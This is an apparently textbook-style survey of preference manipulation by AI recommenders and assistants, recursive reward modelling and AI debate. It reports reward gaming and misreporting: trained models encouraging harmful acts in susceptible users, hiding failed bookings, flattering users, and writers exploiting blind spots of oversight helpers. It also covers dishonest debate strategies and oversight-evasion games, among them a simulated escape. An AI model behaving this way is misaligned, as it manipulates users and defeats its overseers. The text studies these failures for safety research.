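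Carroll and colleagues argue that the numbers can show that converting Bob is best for him only if a point means the same to both versions of Bob. The two versions would also have reason to exaggerate. Natural Bob could overstate his objection until conversion no longer scored best, converted Bob could overstate his enthusiasm in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The same numbers fit another case. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. A nudge would energise her, and she would then want nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people who would object to converting Bob might accept nudging Diana. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no objective that uses only these numbers can treat them differently.

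### Scoring every step by the original preferences

To avoid the problem, a designer might have the recommender learn Bob's preferences at the start and use them throughout. If Bob begins in his natural state, the recommender leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him that way, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him again. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

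Evaluating the system's actions by a person's original preferences can also lead it to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. The best policy according to his original preferences is to encourage him at every step. Becoming a poet changes his preferences, even though the objective doesn't reward that change. He now dislikes the life, and each step is worth −10 by his new preferences.

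### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose which preferences count. The table shows what an optimal system would do with Bob and with Derek. The results for Bob apply if he starts in his natural state and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Preferences that score step $t$ | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at step $t$ | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
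| Final | Those the person has at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Can lock preferences in, or make the person miserable later |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at step $t$ without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences, and can still influence them |
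| Constrained real-time | Those at step $t$, using only policies that leave the course of preferences unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Those at step $t$, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Limits what the system can do, and still allows immediate influence |
| Privileged | One set that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Requires the designer to know which preferences are right |
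| ParetoUD | All the preferences the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

A system optimizing the final objective would convert Bob even with a horizon of one step, because after a single push he values that push at 100. Carroll and colleagues think reinforcement learning from human feedback can resemble this objective, since raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

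ParetoUD is their own proposal. It requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning that every possible version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where switching to another passing policy can't help one version of the person without hurting another. The system leaves Bob alone because natural Bob vetoes conspiracy content, and it leaves Diana on the couch for the same reason.

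ParetoUD can also allow questionable influence. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, a situation he values at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he drinks two. No version of Charlie considers this worse than inaction, so ParetoUD allows it. But Charlie is now anxious and still missing his target, and he values his situation at −5 under his new preferences. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

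### Why the horizon matters

Theorem 1 gives a condition under which long horizons lead to influence. It concerns a finite, deterministic DR-MDP with two cognitive states, in which a single action changes the person permanently from the first to the second. Let $\bar r_{\text{changed}}$ be the long-run average reward that some policy earns after the change, and $\bar r_{\text{unchanged}}$ the best average available without it. If

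$$\bar r_{\text{changed}} - \bar r_{\text{unchanged}} > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, the real-time objective creates an incentive to change the person whenever the horizon is long enough.

The reason is that the loss from changing someone is limited, while the gain grows with every later step. Suppose the travel assistant loses 30 points in user satisfaction while getting a user to love night trains, then gains 0.1 points on every trip. After 300 trips, the gains make up for the loss. The theorem does not cover Bob, who recovers when the pushing stops, but the same trade-off explains his case.

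Shortening the learner's horizon, as in a myopic design such as an approval-directed agent, removes the incentive for influence that takes many steps to carry out or be rewarded, but not for influence that is rewarded immediately. It can also hide the later harms of influence. Clickbait, for example, earns a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A recommender that looks one step ahead serves it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn how to make its users addicted.

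The best horizon can be hard to find even for one kind of influence. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, suboptimal with two to five, and optimal with six to fifteen. It becomes suboptimal again from sixteen steps onwards because the reward from it shrinks at every step.

### Models that learned to target susceptible users

Williams and colleagues trained the booking assistant in one of four experiments in 2024. In the other three, Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to simulated users about personal problems, advised them on whether to try something harmful for the first time, and answered their political questions.

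Users in the therapy-style conversations wanted to do things such as take drugs or steal, and they rated the model well when it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model began to encourage them. In the advice experiment, users were undecided about going ahead, and those who did had a good experience that could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the harmful consequences, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to changing what someone wants, though Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic.

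In the next experiment, most of the therapy users resisted this kind of exploitation and gave good ratings to sound advice, while a minority still rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model received background notes suggesting that the minority were gullible or dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while responding appropriately to the rest. It could do this even without notes describing them as gullible, by using other differences between the two groups.

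The remedies they tried were only partly effective:

- **More safety training.** Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy experiment. It did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which made the problem harder to notice.
- **Filtering.** Another language model removed conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.
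- **Testing.** Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on user feedback. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference from the original model disappeared.

Harmful behaviour also increased in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. Training over horizons of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two, so the experiments do not test the prediction about long horizons. They do show that models trained over short horizons can learn to find and exploit a small group of simulated users.

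### Evidence from real users

User ratings can fail both as a training signal and as a test of a model. OpenAI believes that the changes in its sycophantic GPT-4o update together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the model did well on standard evaluations and users in a trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release check for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts. It has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

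OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. By the analysis of horizons above, this change should discourage flattery that users come to regret, just as it should discourage clickbait, but it would also reward flattery that changes users enough that they never regret it.

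Meta tested a similar signal in a live product, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The reward included a prediction of whether a user would react to a reply with a heart, which happens to about one message in a thousand. Giving this prediction a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness scores by 4%. A larger weight raised hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the larger one. The model trained with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn to users who had not finished. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

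*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta also spent more than a year improving its chat characters for engagement. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long trials. The team relied mainly on trained annotators because users' reactions were noisy, and used predictions of those reactions only to select training examples. The learned reward was an imperfect guide to engagement. On user conversations, the reward model rated one version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but engagement depth, the team's measure of effort among engaged users, was 2.9% lower. Week-long trials are also too short to reveal slow changes in what users want from a companion.

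Engagement depth, the average amount of activity among users who engage at all, measures use, not what people come to believe or want. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how sycophancy affects people's judgment. In the experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot can therefore shift a user's judgment and also earn the chatbot a better rating. Participants answered straight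 afterwards, so the experiment does not show how long the shift lasts.

Severe cases seem to be rare in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for any that could distort a user's beliefs, lead to value judgments that were not really the user's own, or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received more thumbs-up than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

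These figures mostly measure potential harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. In some transcripts, though, users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later said they regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

### Which influence is legitimate

If we cannot distinguish Bob's case from Diana's by the numbers, we might be able to do so by people's preferences about their own preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one cognitive state to another, which a DR-MDP cannot express directly. Diana might dislike every nudge and still want to become someone who exercises, while natural Bob would not want to become a conspiracy theorist.

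But an assistant can change these higher-order preferences too. Bob may be glad of his conversion afterward, just as Alice ended up content with her unhealthy diet. Counting his later approval gives the assistant an incentive to produce it, but counting only his earlier approval means he can never come to endorse a change that he could not have appreciated in advance.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, place higher-order preferences in a wider account that distinguishes immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, which can conflict. In their view, designers should govern how all of these develop, so that changes rest on accurate beliefs, do not result from manipulation and are ones people endorse on reflection. They point out that societies already shape preferences on purpose, for example through moral education and anti-smoking campaigns.

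They also argue that no system is neutral. Even asking about a preference can alter it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. This is a problem for any definition that measures influence against a do-nothing baseline. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice, but they see this as a reason for more caution.

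Sharma and colleagues give assistants less room to shape values. They hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgment risks disempowering the user, even if it means well. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. It would be wrong for the assistant to pressure them to put either economic needs or the environment first. On this view, an assistant may change someone's behaviour or let them defer to it, provided that their beliefs stay accurate and their judgments and actions still reflect their own values. A nudge to Diana could pass this test if she values her health, but a campaign to make her value it might not. Kanwal and Tran's public health examples suggest that they would sometimes allow the campaign.

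Applying either view requires knowing why someone's preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow a legitimate change in moral preferences, such as one that comes from thinking through all the information, but might ignore other changes. The paper suggests weighting earlier and later judgments differently when the change is legitimate, and using training methods that tolerate noise when the judgments merely fluctuate. A record of ratings shows that a judgment changed but not why, so a designer would need other evidence to choose between these methods.

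The question also arises for whole societies, whose values shift between generations or when conditions change abruptly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that personalised assistants fail to account for such shifts because they target each user's current preferences. It studies how the strength of alignment interacts with the changing environment, the structure of social networks and the differences between people. A do-nothing baseline for a whole society would have to describe how its values would have developed without AI assistants, but once most people use them, no unaffected group remains to observe.

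## Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling as a way for people to judge work that is too long or too technical for them to check alone. Systems trained on easier tasks help the user evaluate harder ones, and the resulting evaluations are used to train the next system. The paper sets aside the question of whose preferences a system should serve.

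### Two levels of one example

Suppose a transport ministry wants an AI system to write a 300-page report on a proposed night-train line. No official has time to read every draft, so if officials rated the drafts without help, their ratings would mostly reflect the first few pages.

At the first level, officials train two helpers with the usual reward-model loop. One helper checks a single claim against its source, and the other summarises a single chapter. An official can judge their work by reading the source or the chapter.

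At the second level, a new system, the writer, drafts whole reports. The helpers summarise each chapter and list the claims that failed the check. An official reads this digest, looks up a few passages and rates the report. These ratings train a second reward model, which trains the writer. Once trained, the writer could help officials judge a plan for the whole national network.

The user trains agent $A_1$ unaided, and each agent $A_{k-1}$ then helps the user evaluate the next agent, $A_k$. The scheme assumes that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing it, so that each helper's task is simpler than the task it helps to judge. The user does a smaller share of the evaluation at each level.

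The helpers must also cover everything the user cares about. If none of them checks whether the report considered a cheaper bus service, the writer can leave that option out without penalty. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the division omits.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) describes recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for questions too hard for one person. A person $H$ splits a question into subquestions, gives them to copies of the current model $X$, and combines the answers. This team, written $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$, should answer better than $X$ alone. $X$ is then trained to imitate the team, and the person works with copies of the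 improved $X$. Recursive reward modelling differs from this version of amplification in using helpers to produce ratings rather than answers to imitate.

### Who can influence the rating

The writer's reward depends on a chain of causes:

$$\text{report} \rightarrow \text{summaries and checks} \rightarrow \text{official's beliefs} \rightarrow \text{rating} \rightarrow \text{reward}.$$

The helpers shape what the official believes about the writer's report, so the writer has an incentive to produce reports that look good in the digest. If the summariser usually drops footnotes, for example, the writer can gain by putting an awkward cost in one. This corrupts the evidence without changing the target, because the ministry still wants an accurate report. But if officials have not decided how to weigh cost against emissions, a year of summaries that stress emissions could also change what they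 want.

A helper that the designer trained earlier and then froze gains nothing when the writer scores well. Any bias in its help comes from its own training, in which officials may have preferred summaries that were pleasant to read. But Leike and colleagues note that designers might in practice train all the agents together, and that the agents might share parameters or even be copies of one another. A model rewarded as both helper and writer might then gain by approving the kind of report it writes, depending on how the designer combined the rewards.

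The proposal lists the feedback that trains the reward model among the things an agent might tamper with, along with the reward model's observations, its code and the stored reward. One suggested remedy is to protect all of these better. Another is for the agent to plan with its current reward model, as in the current-reward optimisation that Everitt and colleagues analysed. Planning this way does not help if a slanted summary has already misled the official, because the current reward model has learned the official's mistake.

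Leike and colleagues also favour collecting feedback throughout training, because agents in earlier experiments learned to exploit frozen reward models. As with any updated reward model, the new evidence then comes from the agent's own output, in this case the writer's drafts. But here officials see those drafts mostly through the helpers.

### How an error becomes a target

Suppose the summariser tends to omit maintenance costs. Officials then rate reports with high maintenance costs the same as reports with low ones, and the second reward model learns that these costs do not matter. The writer trains on that reward model and stops mentioning maintenance costs. When the writer later helps to judge the national plan, it leaves maintenance out of its assessment. The omission at the first level thus becomes part of the third level's training target, although no official decided that maintenance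 was unimportant.

Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. They hope designers can dampen them, for instance by using several helpers at once or training agents to look for mistakes. The size of the problem depends heavily on how the errors are related. Suppose there are five levels, each passes on the user's wishes faithfully in 95% of cases, and nothing later repairs a mistake. The wishes then get through all five levels in about 77% of cases if the errors are independent, but in 95% if every level fails in the same cases.

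| Assumption about errors | Faithful after five levels |
|---|---|
| Independent at each level | $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ |
| Independent, with a majority vote of three helpers at each level | 96% |
| The same 5% of cases fail at every level | 95% |
| Independent, and each result needs two correct results from the level below | $0.95^{31} \approx 20\%$ |

When helpers and the levels above them fail on the same cases, the average looks better than it would with independent errors, but the failures are harder to find. If three helpers all overlook maintenance costs, a vote among them won't expose the mistake, and a higher level that also overlooks them will confirm the result. This is a realistic worry if the helpers are copies of one model.

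Training can also make the bad cases more common. Suppose 5% of the writer's drafts exploit the blind spot, which adds 2 points to their reward. Under the idealised formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback, with $c = 1$, training would raise their share to 28%. A helper that was 95% reliable on ordinary drafts would then be much less reliable on the drafts it had to judge.

The last row of the table resembles the structure of the experiments by Christiano and colleagues. In one of their five toy tasks, the model had to apply a shuffling rule up to 63 times by combining the results of fewer applications. At each depth, the team was slightly less accurate than the model was at the depth below, because it needed several of the model's answers at that lower depth to be correct. The method still solved all five tasks almost as fast as training on the true answers. But a hand-written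 program split up the questions, and the simplest questions always received correct answers. The experiments therefore show that errors need not build up when questions are split exactly, but they do not test whether people can split up messier tasks. *Prize for probable problems*, a forum post by a proponent of amplification, lists errors that amplification makes worse as one thing that might defeat the approach.

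### What the proofs cover

The formal results concern how hard a question the user could settle with ideal helpers. Leike and colleagues compare each level to a quantifier in logic. With two levels, the task resembles deciding a statement of the form

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y).$$

The writer proposes a report $x$, the helper responds with $y$, and the user checks $\varphi$, which is simple enough to evaluate directly. Each further level adds another quantifier, which lets the method handle harder problems.

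*AI safety via debate* (2018) matches amplification to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. A later forum post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, argues that amplification and recursive reward modelling can both reach EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Its proof has the person check an enormous computation one step at a time. To find the state of the computation at step $i$, the person asks the model about step $i-1$ and applies a simple rule. The starting state is known, so if the model perfectly reproduces what the person would conclude, every later answer is correct.

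These results assume that training reaches the optimum and that the person never makes a mistake. *AI safety via debate* acknowledges that its theory models judges as "limited but free of error". It also says that ordinary amplification assumes lying is harder than questioning a lie. Because the theorems assume a judge who makes no mistakes and so can't be misled, they put no limit on how far a helper could shift a real official's rating.

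Leike and colleagues sketch a separate argument for safety, by induction. If reward modelling produces an aligned agent at each level and the accumulated error stays within bounds, then the whole hierarchy is aligned. They do not prove either condition. They also do not show that the learning process is unriggable. Showing this would be difficult because the ratings depend on reports and summaries that the agents produce.

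### Early experiments with assisted judges

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarise short sections of novels and then to summarise the summaries. Models trained on the smaller parts helped people give feedback on the larger ones, so they could quickly evaluate a summary of a whole book without having read it. About 5% of the books received summaries that matched human quality. The experiment showed that the basic scheme could work on a real task, but a judge who relies on section summaries cannot notice an event that they all omit.

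*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes models trained to find faults in answers. People who saw a model's critiques found more flaws at every level of severity, in about the same time, and rated the answers lower. They edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques they used. However, the largest increase was in minor flaws, and lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. The critic had also learned from the same pool of people it was helping, so it could have shared some of their blind spots.

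In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained the critic with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so their system is a clear case of one trained model helping people evaluate another. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. But they sometimes invented bugs, which could lead people to make mistakes. Teams of people and critics caught about as many bugs as critics alone and invented fewer.

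### More accurate, or easier to mislead

Later measurements suggest that the answer depends on what the helper shows. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, it scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

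The researchers then gave the human raters different forms of help with the difficult sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. When the helper also showed its verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more directive forms of help made them less accurate. A designer who tests a helper once, on new raters, could therefore overestimate its value.

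Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found no overall advantage from two simple kinds of help. In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that they knew was usually right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second study, people researched the model's answers online, and one group also received the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when these were wrong.

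They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed either alone. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation past one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it would be a poor way to judge stronger systems.

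*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reported a more favourable result. People checked whether claims met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a party who has not responded to a lawsuit. An assistant that cited the relevant passages maintained or improved their precision on every requirement and their recall on six of seven. They sometimes relied on it too much but caught most of its mistakes.

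Assistance can make judges more accurate, particularly when it points them to evidence they can check. But Jain and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues did not train a system on the assisted judgments. In recursive reward modelling, the writer would be trained on them, and would learn from any of the judges' mistakes that raised its ratings. Evidence also provides somewhat less protection at the higher levels, since officials judging a national plan cannot look up most of what their helpers cite.

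### Oversight through several levels

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied chains in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and predict the result from Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

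$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities of success. Adding levels creates more chances to fail but also makes the capability gap at each level smaller. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against an equally capable opponent.

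| Number of levels | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four levels are best here. If the game gave the overseer no advantage, one level would be best, because extra levels would add risk faster than they reduced the gap.

Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings by having language models play four games. They predicted that with a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of levels, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% in finding flaws hidden in code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing at random.

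These estimates are for systems told to defeat their overseers, so they don't predict how often an ordinary writer would mislead an official. The overseers were also models, not people. The researchers measured single steps and multiplied the results, which treats the levels as independent. They acknowledge that dependence between real levels could make errors compound or fade.

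## Debate

*AI safety via debate* proposes a game in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, whose verdict decides which of them gets the reward. A summariser that leaves out maintenance costs can mislead an official until someone mentions them, and debate rewards the second system for doing so.

### The game

Two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

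In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because the judge could have been confidently wrong after any of the earlier statements, the debate continues until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns.

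The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper treats the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings but not others.

### Why a short exchange can be enough

The full tree of arguments and replies about an answer is far too large for a judge to read, so a debate follows only one path through it. Each debater chooses the replies that most weaken the other's case, so an answer that survives the path a capable opponent chooses would probably survive the others.

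Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below $2^{20}$, which is about a million. The judge can test one number but not a million. Alice states a total and says how much of it comes from the lower half of the range and how much from the upper half. The judge checks the addition. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After twenty splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice's total is right, Bob has no winning reply.

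The general result replaces the human with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question $q$. On its own, $H$ can answer the questions in the class P. If one system supplies evidence $x$ for $H$ to check, the pair can answer those in NP. Each further turn adds another quantifier, as each level does in recursive reward modelling:

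$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots).$$

Debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. Amplification with ideal helpers reaches the same class.

This theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Like the results on amplification, it also assumes an error-free judge and perfect training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn from the verdicts what the judge accepts. It identifies problems that two opposing debaters can never learn to answer correctly, although two cooperating debaters would make only a limited number of mistakes.

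### What opposition corrects

Each debater is rewarded when the judge rules in its favour, so both have an incentive to influence the judge's beliefs. The designs that Everitt and colleagues analysed try to remove such incentives, whereas debate leaves them in place and relies on the opponent to correct the result. A misleading statement about a factual question corrupts only the evidence, but when the question is what the judge would like, a debater can also change the target. In the vacation example, Alice could win by giving the judge a taste for cold weather.

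Suppose an official must choose between a night train and a coach service, and the train is better. The official gives each side points for its case. The side with more points earns 1 and the other loses 1. The real evidence is worth 3 points for the train and 2 for the coach. The coach's debater can add a false claim about running costs, which adds 2 points if nobody answers it. If the train's debater produces the real accounts, the official instead deducts 2 points from the coach's side.

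| Situation | Points for the train | Points for the coach | Payoff to the train's debater | Payoff to the coach's debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real evidence only | 3 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| False claim, unanswered | 3 | 4 | −1 | +1 |
| False claim, exposed | 3 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Official always gives coaches 2 extra points | 3 | 4 | −1 | +1 |

The train's debater wins if it exposes the false claim and loses if it doesn't, so a capable debater will expose it, and the coach's debater then gains nothing by lying. In the last row, the official has a prejudice that no rebuttal removes, so the train's debater loses whatever it says. If debaters choose their own answers, training will teach both of them to recommend the coach, and the official will stop hearing the case for the train.

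A judge's bias about style does less damage if both debaters can exploit it equally. If a judge gives 2 extra points for long speeches, both debaters can earn them, and the same side still wins. The bias can change the result when one debater can exploit it better than the other.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design by how accurate the most persuasive answer is. By that measure, the design in the example fails for this official, no matter how skilled the debaters are.

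### Obfuscated arguments

An opponent may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They fixed several problems by changing the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no solution, and thought the problem might limit both debate and iterated amplification.

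For example, let $N$ be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that $N$ is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice says that $N$ is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and $N$ into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. The rules require him to challenge one, and he almost certainly picks a true one. Alice divides that range again, and the debate ends at a single number, which does not divide $N$. The judge confirms this and Alice wins, although she doesn't know where the error is either.

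Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by having the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The debater who argues for the correct answer then has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing power. But the argument may be impossibly long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that it can be too long to write out even when the AI's own reasoning is short. A system that wrote a large program, for instance, would have to document how and why every piece of it works.

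### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the short exchange, and Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts. But Bob, the estimator, now only says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to find an estimate that is wrong.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
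2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then names a few subclaims whose answers would settle the question.
3. Bob gives a joint probability for the subclaims, which says how likely each combination of answers is.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out the answer it implies. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
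5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, a person answers the small question that remains, and the protocol compares Bob's estimate with that answer.

Suppose Alice argues that $N$ is prime by dividing its possible factors into four ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor, when one of them does. Bob can be certain that exactly one claim is false, and so that $N$ is not prime, while giving each claim a 75% chance of being true. Alice can't find the false claim, so she will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only a quarter. If she divides that range the same way, his next estimate is off by at most a sixteenth. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so hiding the flaw earns her very little.

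The guarantee has two parts. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable in the sense explained below, can expect a payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

whatever Bob does. Here $d$ is the number of levels in her argument and $\rho$ measures its stability. Rewards grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so Alice can recover from early losses once the human's answer exposes Bob's errors. For a dishonest Alice, there is always a Bob, with not much more computing power than hers, who keeps her average payoff down to

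$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. If training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob makes his best reply to it, Alice answers almost all questions correctly. Designers can check whether this has happened from her average payoff.

An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. The paper's example is a review in which two thirds of the studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of its $q$ subclaims is wrong has $\rho = q$. The protocol takes less work than checking the whole argument only if $\rho$ is much smaller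 than $q$. Alice loses if she has only unstable arguments for a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from false ones.

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256, so Bob's margin $\eta$ must be even smaller, and the computation he needs grows with $1/\eta^2$. It also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the present authors found and corrected the error, and the definition above is the corrected one.

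### Errors in the human's answers

The theorem treats the person in the last round as an oracle whose answers count as true, and the correct answer to the large question is whatever follows from these small answers. Bob can therefore expose an error that Alice hides, but he can't correct one that people share. If officials wrongly believe that night trains can't carry bicycles, every conclusion that depends on this belief will be wrong in the same way.

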